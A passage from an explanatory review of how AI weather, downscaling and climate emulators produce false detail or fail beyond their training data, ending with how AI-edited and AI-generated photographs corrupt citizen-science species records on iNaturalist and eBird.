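Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and a deterministic version of NeuralGCM should always give the same forecast from the same starting state. The sixth AI model, GenCast, uses random numbers, so Selz and Craig gave it the same ones in every run to leave the starting state as the only difference. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model that simulates individual storms at its finest resolution of 2.5 kilometres.

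They checked six characteristics of the butterfly effect:

1. The disturbance grows very fast at first.
2. It grows where rain is falling.
3. Its pattern differs from the one that ordinary, much larger measurement errors produce.
4. It starts at the smallest scales the model can represent.
5. The diverging wind does most of the early work.
6. Forecasts have a time limit, however small the initial error.

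ICON showed all six characteristics. At its finest resolution, the DKE grew by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. Most AI models produce smoother fields than their grids would allow, but this smoothness alone would not explain a failure to show the characteristics. ICON at 80 kilometres, with about as little fine detail as most of the AI models, still showed all six, at least qualitatively.

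No AI model had all six, and Pangu-Weather and Aurora had none. Their forecasts drifted apart slowly from the start, and the pattern resembled ordinary forecast uncertainty and had little to do with rain. The rotating wind accounted for most of the drift. The diverging wind contributed between 30% and 40%, compared with more than half in ICON.

In GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast, tiny disturbances did grow faster at first, but as evenly scattered noise. When Selz and Craig moved FourCastNet and NeuralGCM from graphics processors to ordinary ones, the fast growth vanished. On graphics processors these models calculate with fewer digits, and the rounding errors can be larger than the disturbances being tested. GraphCast's noise shrank to about a fifth on an ordinary processor. Selz and Craig could not check GenCast this way because it ran only on graphics processors, but its early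 growth was weak. The stochastic version of NeuralGCM, run with fixed random numbers, behaved much like the deterministic one.

The models therefore give different limits on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Selz and Craig varied the initial error over three orders of magnitude and measured how long each set of forecasts took to drift apart by a fixed amount. ICON's limit was 12 to 13 days. GraphCast's was about 15 days on a graphics processor and 17 on an ordinary one, so its limit depended partly on the hardware. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no limit, because every reduction in the initial error extended the forecast time.

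Selz and Craig blame the training data. Even a good estimate of the current weather has errors about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in their test, so a model trained on such estimates cannot learn what a tiny disturbance does. A deterministic model can then do no better than give nearly the same forecast with and without the disturbance. This would explain why the network's design made so little difference and why the hybrid NeuralGCM also failed.

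*Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025) reports skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks, given accurate starting conditions, and argues that meteorologists have set the limit of predictability too low. Forecasts that match real weather deserve more weight than simulations of how small hypothetical disturbances grow. But a model in which small errors don't grow quickly would suggest that weather is predictable far ahead whether or not it is, so this evidence needs support from a model that does simulate that growth.

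The lack of a butterfly effect may not harm everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig say they see no sign of harm, because real starting states contain errors so large that tiny ones hardly matter. After about two days, all their models' forecasts drifted apart at a similar rate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) likewise found that AI and physics-based forecasts behave similarly after large initial disturbances, and treats as an open question why models without a butterfly effect forecast so well. In Chen's test, where the models generated their ensembles as usual, the spread at wavelengths of at least 4,000 kilometres matched ECMWF's after about 12 hours.

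Selz and Craig name two possible exceptions, heavy storms over a continent and tropical cyclones that move into the middle latitudes. In both, small-scale errors may spread to larger scales quickly enough to spoil the forecast downstream. The day they tested had heavy storms over North America, but they measured only how disturbances grew, not whether real forecasts downstream got worse.

### One coarse value, many fine maps

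Scientists can at least compare a forecast with the weather that follows. Downscaling has a further difficulty, because more than one fine-scale pattern can match the same coarse input. Suppose a coarse grid cell averages 5 mm of rain and contains four fine cells. Each fine cell could have 5 mm, or one could have 20 mm and the others none. If each fine cell is a valley with a frog pond, every pond gets rain in the first case, but only one does in the second.

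If the rain fell in only one cell and nothing in the coarse data indicates which, a model trained on squared error would predict 5 mm everywhere, the average of the four possible maps. A diffusion model would draw a sharp map with 20 mm in one cell, which looks like real rain but puts it in the wrong cell three times out of four. Checking the map against the coarse value would not reveal the error, because all four possible maps match that value.

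A well-calibrated ensemble of sharp maps would put the rain in each cell in a quarter of the maps. The ecologist can correctly infer from this that any one pond has a 25% chance of rain, but she can't use a single map to determine which pond filled.

Real downscaling models use more than a single number. Winds, humidity and the shape of the land narrow the range of possible fine-scale maps, more in some places than in others.

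### CorrDiff in new regions

CorrDiff is a widely cited downscaling system in which a regression network predicts the average fine map and a diffusion model then adds detail. *Assessing the Geographic Generalization and Physical Consistency of Generative Models* (Saccardi, Pierzyna and colleagues, 2025) tests three models retrained on Central Europe: CorrDiff, its regression network alone, and an ensemble of networks called U-Nets. The models were trained to turn ERA5 fields with 25-kilometre cells into the 5.5-kilometre fields of CERRA, a finer European reanalysis. Training covered 2014 to 2020, and the tests used six months of 2021.

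The tests also included two regions that the models had not seen. One covered Iberia and Morocco. The other was labelled Northern Scandinavia, although its coordinates enclose mostly Finland, Belarus and western Russia. The average temperature errors, in degrees Celsius, were:

| Model | Central Europe | Iberia and Morocco | "Northern Scandinavia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 0.60 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
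| Regression stage alone | 0.62 | 1.46 | 1.47 |
| U-Net ensemble | 0.62 | 1.36 | 1.30 |

Of the three models, CorrDiff had the smallest temperature error in Central Europe and the largest in both new regions. Someone who chose a model by its temperature error in Central Europe would therefore have picked the least accurate one for Morocco. Wind errors grew less than temperature errors did. CorrDiff's average error for the eastward wind rose from 0.66 metres per second in Central Europe to 1.07 and 1.02 in the new regions.

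Even in Central Europe, the winds had a fault that didn't show in the spectra of the eastward and northward winds or of their energy. Those spectra followed the reference closely, but the spectra of rotation and divergence did not. This is partly because rotation and divergence depend on how quickly the wind changes from place to place, which magnifies errors in short waves. If two waves both have a strength of 1 metre per second, but one is 500 kilometres long and the other 25, the short one contributes 20 times as much to the slope and 400 times as much to its power spectrum. A small shortage of fine detail in the wind therefore becomes a large one in the divergence.

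However, Saccardi and colleagues also found a mismatch in the long waves, where this magnification is weak. They infer that the models did not learn some of the relations between the two wind components. The components can each be realistic but incompatible with each other, as can a temperature and a humidity.

Saccardi's group then retrained the models with an added penalty for spectral errors. The spectra of rotation and divergence moved closer to the reference, and the regression stage with the penalty did better on this measure than the full CorrDiff. The ordinary errors changed much less. In Central Europe they stayed about the same, and in "Northern Scandinavia" the U-Nets' temperature error rose from 1.30 to 1.41 degrees, although their wind errors fell. The penalty appears to improve how much detail a model adds, but a matching spectrum is weak evidence that the detail is in the right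 place.

### Rain that no simulation produced

Rain is harder to downscale than temperature because most of it can fall in a few grid cells. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (Legasa, Doury and colleagues, 2026) trained emulators to reproduce daily rainfall in a regional climate model of France and north-eastern Spain, on cells of about 12.5 kilometres. The inputs were the same model's winds, temperature, humidity and pressure, coarsened to about 150 kilometres, which avoids any mismatch between two climate models. These inputs still only partly determine the rainfall. Even a good deterministic emulator reached a rank correlation of only about 0.83 with the regional model's rainfall once the seasonal cycle was removed.

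The comparison included two diffusion models and a deterministic emulator with a training measure designed for rain. A fourth emulator predicted a separate range of rainfall for each cell. Its samples had sensible values in each cell, but the rain appeared as disconnected specks because the emulator drew each cell's value independently of its neighbours.

Both diffusion models were tested on the period from 2005 to 2100, under an emissions scenario that was not in their training data. They reproduced the long-term statistics very well, and their maps had realistic detail at every scale. Even on the wettest few percent of days, they underestimated the region's average rainfall by at most 1 mm.

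Legasa's group then picked eight days and generated 1,000 maps for each with every emulator that could produce more than one. The hardest was the day with the most rain in any single cell, when more than 250 mm fell in places. Once the group had averaged each cell with its neighbours, the deterministic emulator was up to 148.7 mm short. Each diffusion model's wettest map was also short, by up to 50.6 mm for one model and 54.9 mm for the other. Some of the generated storms were also in the wrong place. On a day of drizzle, the diffusion models instead produced a wider variety of rain patterns than the large-scale weather seemed to justify.

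Interpreting the shortfall requires some care because Legasa's group chose the day for being extreme. Even with a perfect ensemble of 1,000 maps, the true rainfall in any one cell would exceed every value in the ensemble about once in 1,001 days, or about 35 times in the 96-year test period. A record-breaking day is likely to be one of those days. A miss of 50 mm is still large enough to be worrying. Counting how often the true rainfall falls outside the ensemble on all days would show how much of the miss is due to the choice of day.

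Legasa and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are good tools for rainfall statistics but cannot yet replace the regional model for the most severe local storms. A planner could use them now to estimate the distribution of daily rain over France, but an engineer who sizes a culvert from the largest value in the ensemble could build it too small.

### Ensembles that cannot locate their errors

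If a single fine map is partly a guess, the spread of an ensemble should show where the map is likely to be wrong. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (Bonte, De Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tests this for *nowcasts*, forecasts of rain over the next hour or two that start from radar images. The study compares LDCast, a diffusion model, with STEPS, an older method that moves the current rain along with the wind and adds random variation. Each produced 50-member ensembles for ten showery and ten steady-rain events over Belgium, on a 320 by 320 kilometre grid with one-kilometre pixels.

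Both did well on the usual test of calibration, which checks whether the spread of an ensemble equals the typical error of its average. At scales above 5 kilometres, the ratio of spread to error was close to 1. LDCast's spread was mostly a little too small.

The ratio shows how large the errors are but not where they occur. Bonte's group therefore calculated what fraction of the map of actual errors, from 0 to 1, could be reproduced by combining the 50 members' deviations from their average. Rain errors come in smooth patches, and almost any set of smooth patches can reproduce some of them, so the group needed a benchmark. For this they built artificial ensembles with suitable statistical properties but no information about how that day's rain would develop.

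LDCast's members were no better than the artificial ones at capturing the location of the errors. Neither were those of STEPS, so the problem is not unique to AI. Bonte and colleagues note that LDCast was not trained on Belgian data and that a version tuned to the region might do better. A flood forecaster can use the current ensemble to judge how uncertain the next hour's forecast is overall, but the forecast is not necessarily more reliable in places where all the members agree.

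At larger scales, generated ensembles can contain real information about where forecasts are uncertain. *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, the paper that introduced SEEDS, tests for this kind of hallucination. SEEDS received two forecasts from a physics-based ensemble and generated many more. Between four and ten days ahead, the map of its spread resembled that of the full physics-based ensemble more closely than did the spread of the two input forecasts or the usual spread for the climate. Beyond ten days, the usual climate spread did about as well. The test compared SEEDS with another ensemble rather than with actual forecast errors, so it would not detect mistakes the two shared.

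### When the false detail matters

These faults matter little for forecasting next week's pressure pattern or the likely track of a cyclone. GenCast scores well because it predicts the large scales well, and they dominate its scores. Averaging over a region also reduces the errors. If the noise in 100 neighbouring cells is independent, their mean has a tenth of the noise of a single cell. A shower that is 10 kilometres out of place hardly changes the total for a region 200 kilometres wide.

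Calculations that use differences between neighbouring cells can amplify small errors. Meteorologists estimate rising and sinking air from the divergence of the horizontal wind, so noise too weak to spoil a wind forecast can produce false updraughts. Physics missing from an AI model directly affects research on how storms grow or how far ahead weather is predictable. The risk is also high when people treat the fine grid as local measurements. An ecologist may get a usable figure for July rainfall across a whole river basin from a downscaled map, but if she uses the same map to choose which of four neighbouring valleys to search for frogs, her choice may depend on the random noise the model started from.

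## What happens when conditions go beyond the training data?

Most tests for false detail in weather and downscaling models used weather similar to the training data. But forecasts matter most when the weather is extreme, and climate projections concern a future warmer than any period on record. AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of data. A network has no example of a storm stronger than any in those years, so it can forecast one well only if it has learned physical relationships that still hold outside the data.

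### Cyclone forecasts without strong cyclones in training

Meteorologists call an extreme event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but missing from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such events by retraining FourCastNet, NVIDIA's AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale.

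Removing the strong cyclones also shrank the training dataset by a quarter. Sun's group therefore trained a control version on a dataset of the same size that kept the strong cyclones but left out other moments at random. They trained another version on all the data. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting values and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. Each copy forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, so each version produced 255 forecasts per storm.

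Hurricane Lee of 2023 was a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Forecasts from the full and control versions lagged about a day behind, but nearly all of them reached Category 5. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

Across the 20 storms, forecasts from this version did reasonably well for about a day if they started while the cyclone was still weak. The predicted strength then levelled off near the limit of the training data. Forecasts that started when the cyclone was already stronger than any in the training data predicted that it would weaken.

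The reduced dataset still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from storms in the middle latitudes. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. The two kinds of storm have different wind patterns at the same pressure, and training on mid-latitude storms did not help the network with tropical cyclones.

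Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Sun's group trained more versions of the model, leaving out strong cyclones from either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, then tested each version on Category 5 storms in that same ocean. Every test storm strengthened in the forecasts, many to well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the version trained on all the data. These results were surprising because the input data implicitly encode location, so the network could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

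### No warning in the forecast

A forecaster who received one of the failed forecasts would have seen an ordinary Category 3 hurricane. The usual scores would not have raised suspicion either, because the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the strongest ones. Retraining with a new random seed can expose underspecification, but it would not have exposed this error because all five copies of that version shared it.

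Physics offers another check. Above the layer of air that surface friction slows down, the forces on air circling a cyclone nearly balance:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V_g^2}{r} + fV_g$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $V_g$ is the wind speed that balances the forces, $g$ is gravity, and $f$ accounts for the Earth's rotation. For example, at 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires the pressure surface to rise by about 5 metres per kilometre outwards.

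The cyclones in ERA5 obey this balance, but those in FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. A user could have detected this from the output alone, but it would not have helped her identify the bad forecasts, because the version trained on all the data violated the balance about as much and still forecast the cyclones fairly well.

A few forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulations had become unstable. They later broke down, which made this failure easier to spot.

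The experiment covers one early AI model and one type of storm. Because other models learn in the same way, Sun and colleagues expect them to fail in the same way, but describe this as speculation.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on real events instead. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a land grid cell went beyond the most extreme value for that cell and calendar month in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. By this count, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

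Zhang's group compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperatures. For record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if something limited how far the forecasts could exceed it. The results for 2018 were similar.

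The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same records, so agreement between GraphCast and Pangu-Weather may reflect a shared error rather than independent confirmation.

Results are less consistent for individual events. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

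### A cap or an average?

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is unfair. Deterministic AI models such as GraphCast forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes because they are trained to minimize squared error, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose a town has a 20% chance of reaching 40 °C tomorrow and an 80% chance of reaching 35 °C. The average is 36 °C. If the town does reach 40 °C, a forecast of 36 °C is four degrees too low, even if the forecast reflects the odds exactly.

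If a test includes only days when a record occurred, averages will therefore always be too mild. This also applies to the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On record days, HRES was warmer than that average in more than 80% of cases.

Wessel's group therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The AI models were FGN and an operational version of GenCast, an older model from the same company. One measure was the Brier score, the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For record heat three days ahead, FGN's score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN's ensemble and 11–21% for GenCast's.

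Weather services routinely correct their ensembles statistically before issuing a forecast. A simple correction of this kind reduced the share of records that ECMWF missed to 9–16%, as low as FGN's, but improved ECMWF's Brier score by only 14%.

The argument about averages probably explains much of the apparent cap, but it doesn't account for everything Zhang's group found. They also shifted the forecasts up and down before counting the predicted records, which should compensate for forecasts that are generally too mild. HRES still had the better trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

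Record heat in 2022 is also a weaker test of extrapolation than Sun's cyclones, because a July temperature that breaks the record in London has many precedents in Spain. Sun and colleagues point out that AI weather models often scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a local record may not be an unusual input. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar extremes in other regions may have made this possible. Both studies of records define a record separately for each grid cell, whereas Sun's group removed strong tropical cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

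The ranking also depends on which data count as the truth. Wessel's group mainly used the starting states of HRES, which are ECMWF's estimates of the current weather. These contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. By contrast, in tests on 2020, an older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when ERA5 was the truth and came last when the HRES starting states were.

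Wessel's group also checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations. Both operational AI models again outperformed ECMWF's ensemble, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, a far worse result than against the gridded data. A user who relies on the gridded score would be overconfident in forecasts for a particular place.

### Newer models still make cyclones too weak

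Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*) compared GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. They scored the 2025 forecasts by how much probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual location. FGN did better than ECMWF on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did better on 78%. But both AI models underestimated the strongest winds, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%.

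Some of this weakness may be inherited from ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. Developers had fine-tuned both models on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger cyclones, but their predicted cyclone strengths remained closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause.

The models preserved the relationship between wind and pressure. Across the forecasts, the rank correlation between a cyclone's strongest wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. This physical consistency is encouraging, but it makes the error harder to detect, because a user who checks whether wind and pressure fit together would accept a cyclone that is too weak in both.

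AI models usually predict cyclone tracks well because the large-scale winds that steer the storms are not rare. Unusual tracks are harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

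Developers could add artificial extremes to the training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets software calculate how small changes in the starting state alter the outcome. They adjusted the starting state for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm developed into one much like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.

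An artificial storm is useful for training only if it could really happen, and no observation can confirm that. Sun and colleagues consider physics-based models a more promising source of storms than generative AI, which nobody has yet shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data. They suggest using quick AI forecasts to pick out the physics-based simulations heading towards a rare event, then adding the resulting storms to the AI model's training data. Sun describes a similar feedback loop between AI and physics-based models in a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026).

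### Seasons as a stand-in for climate change

Nobody can yet check a climate projection for 2080 against what happened, as forecasters can with a weather forecast after a few days. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the seasons to test emulators instead. If researchers train an emulator only on winters and test it on summers, the temperature and humidity change but the laws of physics stay the same.

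They first checked whether success across seasons predicts success across decades. They took 200 designs for a small network that estimates monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure surface. They trained each design on one season and tested it on the opposite one, then retrained it from scratch on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that did better across seasons also tended to do better across decades. In the fourth, the change in climate had too little effect on the errors to separate good designs from bad ones.

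The main test used ClimSim, a benchmark based on a ten-year climate simulation. Its emulators replace only the part of a climate model that calculates how clouds and other processes too small for the grid affect each column of air. Stanley-Clamp's group tested seven designs, including five of the best entries in a public competition. They trained each design separately on each season in each of four regions, using three random seeds, which produced 336 models. They tested each model on the other three seasons.

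Summer weather may simply be harder to predict than winter weather, so a larger error in summer would not prove that an emulator generalises badly. Stanley-Clamp's group therefore used a ratio:

$$e = \frac{\text{error on summer data after training on winter}}{\text{error on summer data after training on summer}}$$

If the two errors are 3 and 2, the ratio is 1.5, so training on the wrong season has increased the error by half. In every region and design, the ratio generally rose as the difference between the two seasons grew, although for some variables another season was better training data than the season itself.

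Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data, but seven designs and one simulation can't support such a broad claim. The test is also harsher than normal use because developers usually train an emulator on all four seasons, and easier because a summer in 2080 may bring conditions that no season in today's data contains.

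Built-in physics made the predictions more robust. To predict sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, the group built a model from standard physical formulas, with only 38 adjustable parameters. This model lost the least accuracy when moved from one season to another, but it was the least accurate within a season. The group also built a set of small networks that handled clear and cloudy skies separately. This set was more robust than the other networks and more accurate within a season than the formula-based model.

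Much earlier work on emulators did not test them in other climates. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues cite ten examples, but their list is not a systematic survey, so it doesn't show what share of emulators have gone untested. The studies that did test other climates typically used three or fewer scenarios, often an unrealistic one in which the whole sea surface warms by the same amount.

### Training on a warmer climate

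Developers can avoid some extrapolation by including warmer climates in the training data. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) does this with ACE2, the research institute Ai2's emulator of the global atmosphere. The researchers coupled ACE2 to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single layer that stores heat, and trained it on output from a physics-based climate model run with different amounts of carbon dioxide.

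The emulator reproduced the climate that the physics-based model settles into as carbon dioxide changes. Its maps of temperature and rainfall change were at least as accurate as those of a physics-based baseline. This is a good result for a demanding task, but the training data included raised carbon dioxide, so it is not evidence that an emulator trained only on today's climate could do the same.

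The choice of training simulations may matter as much as their number. The researchers compared an emulator trained only on settled climates with one trained only on a simulation in which carbon dioxide keeps rising. In settled climates, high carbon dioxide always comes with a warm ocean, so a network could attribute the warm air to either. The frog records have the same ambiguity if all the wet sites are also cool. While carbon dioxide is rising, ocean warming lags behind, which helps separate the two effects. An emulator trained only on settled climates might therefore warm the air too quickly after a sudden jump in carbon dioxide, though each map it produced could still look like a plausible warm climate.

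The slab ocean is an idealisation that leaves out changes in ocean circulation and sea ice, both of which can amplify warming. The researchers acknowledge this, but someone who received only the finished maps could not tell that these effects were missing.

### A straight line against neural networks

A much simpler method can sometimes beat a neural network at climate projection. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) tests linear pattern scaling, which fits a straight line in each grid cell:

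$$\hat{y} = a + bT$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted local temperature or rainfall, $T$ is the global average temperature, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for that cell. If July rainfall in the frogs' basin falls by 4 mm for each degree of global warming, three degrees of warming reduces it by 12 mm.

The test used ClimateBench, a standard benchmark in which emulators predict yearly climate maps from global quantities such as greenhouse gas levels. Pattern scaling scored better than the deep-learning emulators on local rainfall, even though rainfall is known to respond nonlinearly to warming.

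Chance variation in the benchmark may have helped pattern scaling. Some simulated years and decades are wetter than others by chance, so researchers average several simulations to reduce this noise. The average of $n$ independent simulations has $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the noise of a single one. ClimateBench's targets average only three, which leaves about 58% of the noise, while an average of 50 would leave about 14%. A flexible neural network can fit some of this noise as if it were a real pattern, much more easily than a straight line can. In experiments with a set of 50 simulations, pattern scaling often did better relative to a neural network when the training data were noisier.

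The result therefore reflects the benchmark as much as the methods. A network that scores worse than a straight-line fit on ClimateBench may still represent the underlying climate change better, but three simulations are too few to tell. Developers who want to show that a network has learned a real nonlinear response need to compare it with a straight-line fit on larger ensembles.

Pattern scaling is also useful to someone who has only the finished projection, because running it for comparison takes little computing power. Suppose a network's 2080 rainfall projection for the frogs' basin is far from the straight-line estimate. The network may have found a real nonlinear effect, fitted noise or extrapolated badly. The ecologist can't tell which from the gap alone, but it is a reason to look at physics-based simulations of that basin before she relies on the map.

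## How do false records and maps enter biodiversity science?

The ecologist's habitat map can be wrong even if the rainfall projection is perfect, because the map also depends on occurrence records, some of which may describe animals that were never there. Most of these records now come from volunteers. The Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF) is an international database that pools species records from many sources. According to *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, citizen science platforms supplied about 20% of GBIF's records in 2001 and over 90% in 2023.

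On iNaturalist, one of the largest of these platforms, an observer usually uploads a photograph with a place and date and proposes a species, often one that image-recognition software suggested. Other users then confirm or correct the name. A record with good evidence and enough agreement becomes "Research Grade". *iNaturalist mammal observations classified by evidence type* explains that this is the standard for export to GBIF and for use in many studies. An ecologist who downloads thousands of such records for a species distribution model is unlikely to check the photographs.

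### An oriole becomes a blackbird

An iNaturalist user uploaded a photograph of what appeared to be a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil. The species is common in North America, and this would have been its first record in Brazil. The Chinese science outlet 果壳 (Guokr) reports in *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026) that on review the bird turned out to be an epaulet oriole, which is common in Brazil. Google's AI had altered the photograph. The journalist Jackson Ryan describes the upload as innocent in *The Creatures Born From Code*. iNaturalist has since hidden the image.

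Ecologist Alexander Lees of Manchester Metropolitan University and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, discussed the case in a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in July 2026. They also made a similar image by giving Gemini 3, Google's AI model, a genuine photograph of an epaulet oriole and the instruction "make this look better". The new image almost perfectly resembled a red-winged blackbird, which belongs to a different genus. eBird, a platform for bird records, reprints the image in its policy on AI-edited media. Lees and colleagues expect that it would fool both expert ornithologists and image classifiers, but the caption mentions no test on either.

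Press accounts sometimes merge the two episodes. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, a reprinted Guardian report, attributes the request to make the picture "look better" to the Brazilian photographer. The caption shows only that the researchers used those words. Either way, this vague request was enough to change the species shown in the picture.

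Ordinary photo software brightens or sharpens existing pixels. A generative editor produces a new picture guided by the old one and the instruction, and fills in unclear parts with something typical of its training images. Photographers have taken far more pictures of red-winged blackbirds than of epaulet orioles, which both Guokr and the commentary suggest as a possible cause of the switch. This is plausible, but a single pair of species can't confirm it, and the training data are not public.

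Guokr also tested several editing tools. Two tools were asked to make a photograph of a distant black kite clearer. The bird was seen from behind with its head out of view, and both tools added a head. The kite then seemed to be facing the camera, but its wings lacked the white patches that a black kite has underneath. In a photograph of a sooty-headed bulbul, which has a dark brown iris, one tool made the iris yellow and another made it red. Including the species name in the instruction improved the eye, but the red patch under the tail then spread down to the legs. These trials are too few to show how often such errors happen, but they show that giving the software the correct species name doesn't ensure a correct picture.

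### Why edited photographs are harder to catch

Any wrong detail can expose a wholly invented picture. In November 2025, a photograph on a Scottish birding site appeared to show a willow tit, which is very rarely found in north-east Scotland. Ryan reports that Lees recognised the photograph as a fake from the bird's deformed feet and beak.

An edited photograph starts with a real animal in its real surroundings, and the error may be confined to a few feathers. One of eBird's examples shows a grasshopper sparrow before and after AI enhancement. The software removed the food from the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place and added a dark stripe beside the throat, which many sparrows have but grasshopper sparrows don't. eBird warns that its curators could find such an image very hard to detect.

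Everything else about the record is also genuine. The observer was at that place on that date, saw a bird and will sincerely say so if asked. In the iNaturalist forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy*, users suggest checking a suspicious account for a sudden run of perfect pictures. That may expose someone who generates many observations from nothing, but is less likely to catch an experienced birdwatcher who cleaned up one blurry shot.

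The Brazilian record attracted attention because the blackbird was so far outside its usual range. If the software had turned the oriole into another common Brazilian bird, the location would have raised no doubts. An edit that turns a rare bird into a common one may be worse for conservation, because it removes a valuable record and few people double-check reports of common birds.

Lees told Ryan that problems with noise removal and "beautifying" are probably much more common than attempts to pass off a fully generated picture as a record. eBird therefore rejects AI "enhance" tools but accepts cropping, moderate sharpening and very light noise reduction. It prefers a blurry original to a reconstructed image, even though poor photographs also lead to misidentifications. Other users can at least see that a blurry picture is weak evidence.

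### Animals that never existed

Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist, has identified more than 26,000 observations on iNaturalist. One upload to the site showed a dead leaf mantis, supposedly from a forest in Malaysia. He did not recognize the shape of the head, the antennae or the pattern on the body, and he concluded that the image was AI-generated. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) describes it as the second AI-generated mantis on the site and much more plausible than the first, which had obviously impossible anatomy. In an earlier note, *Synthetic Species* (2026), Anderson calls on the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature to ban AI-generated images from taxonomic practice.

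In the forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*, one iNaturalist user called the first note a self-published opinion piece with no study behind it and argued that people have little incentive to fake observations. Others pointed out that naturalists have faked records for centuries. Ryan gives an example from the 1700s, a yellow butterfly with a blue moon on each wing that Linnaeus included in a book. The Danish entomologist Fabricius later noticed that somebody had added the moons by hand.

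The objection is fair about frequency, since two mantis cases are too few to show a trend. But forging pictures has become much easier, and so has imitating bad photography. A participant in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash & Species Accuracy* thread gave Gemini their own sharp photograph of a moth and slightly blurred one of a jumping spider, and asked for a new image based on each. The new spider picture had believable blur and sensor noise. Another user admitted to having spotted fakes by whether they looked "too good to be genuine", which would not work on a picture like this. A reverse image search would not help either, because it finds copied photographs and the generated pictures exist nowhere else.

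### What 1,400 flags can tell us

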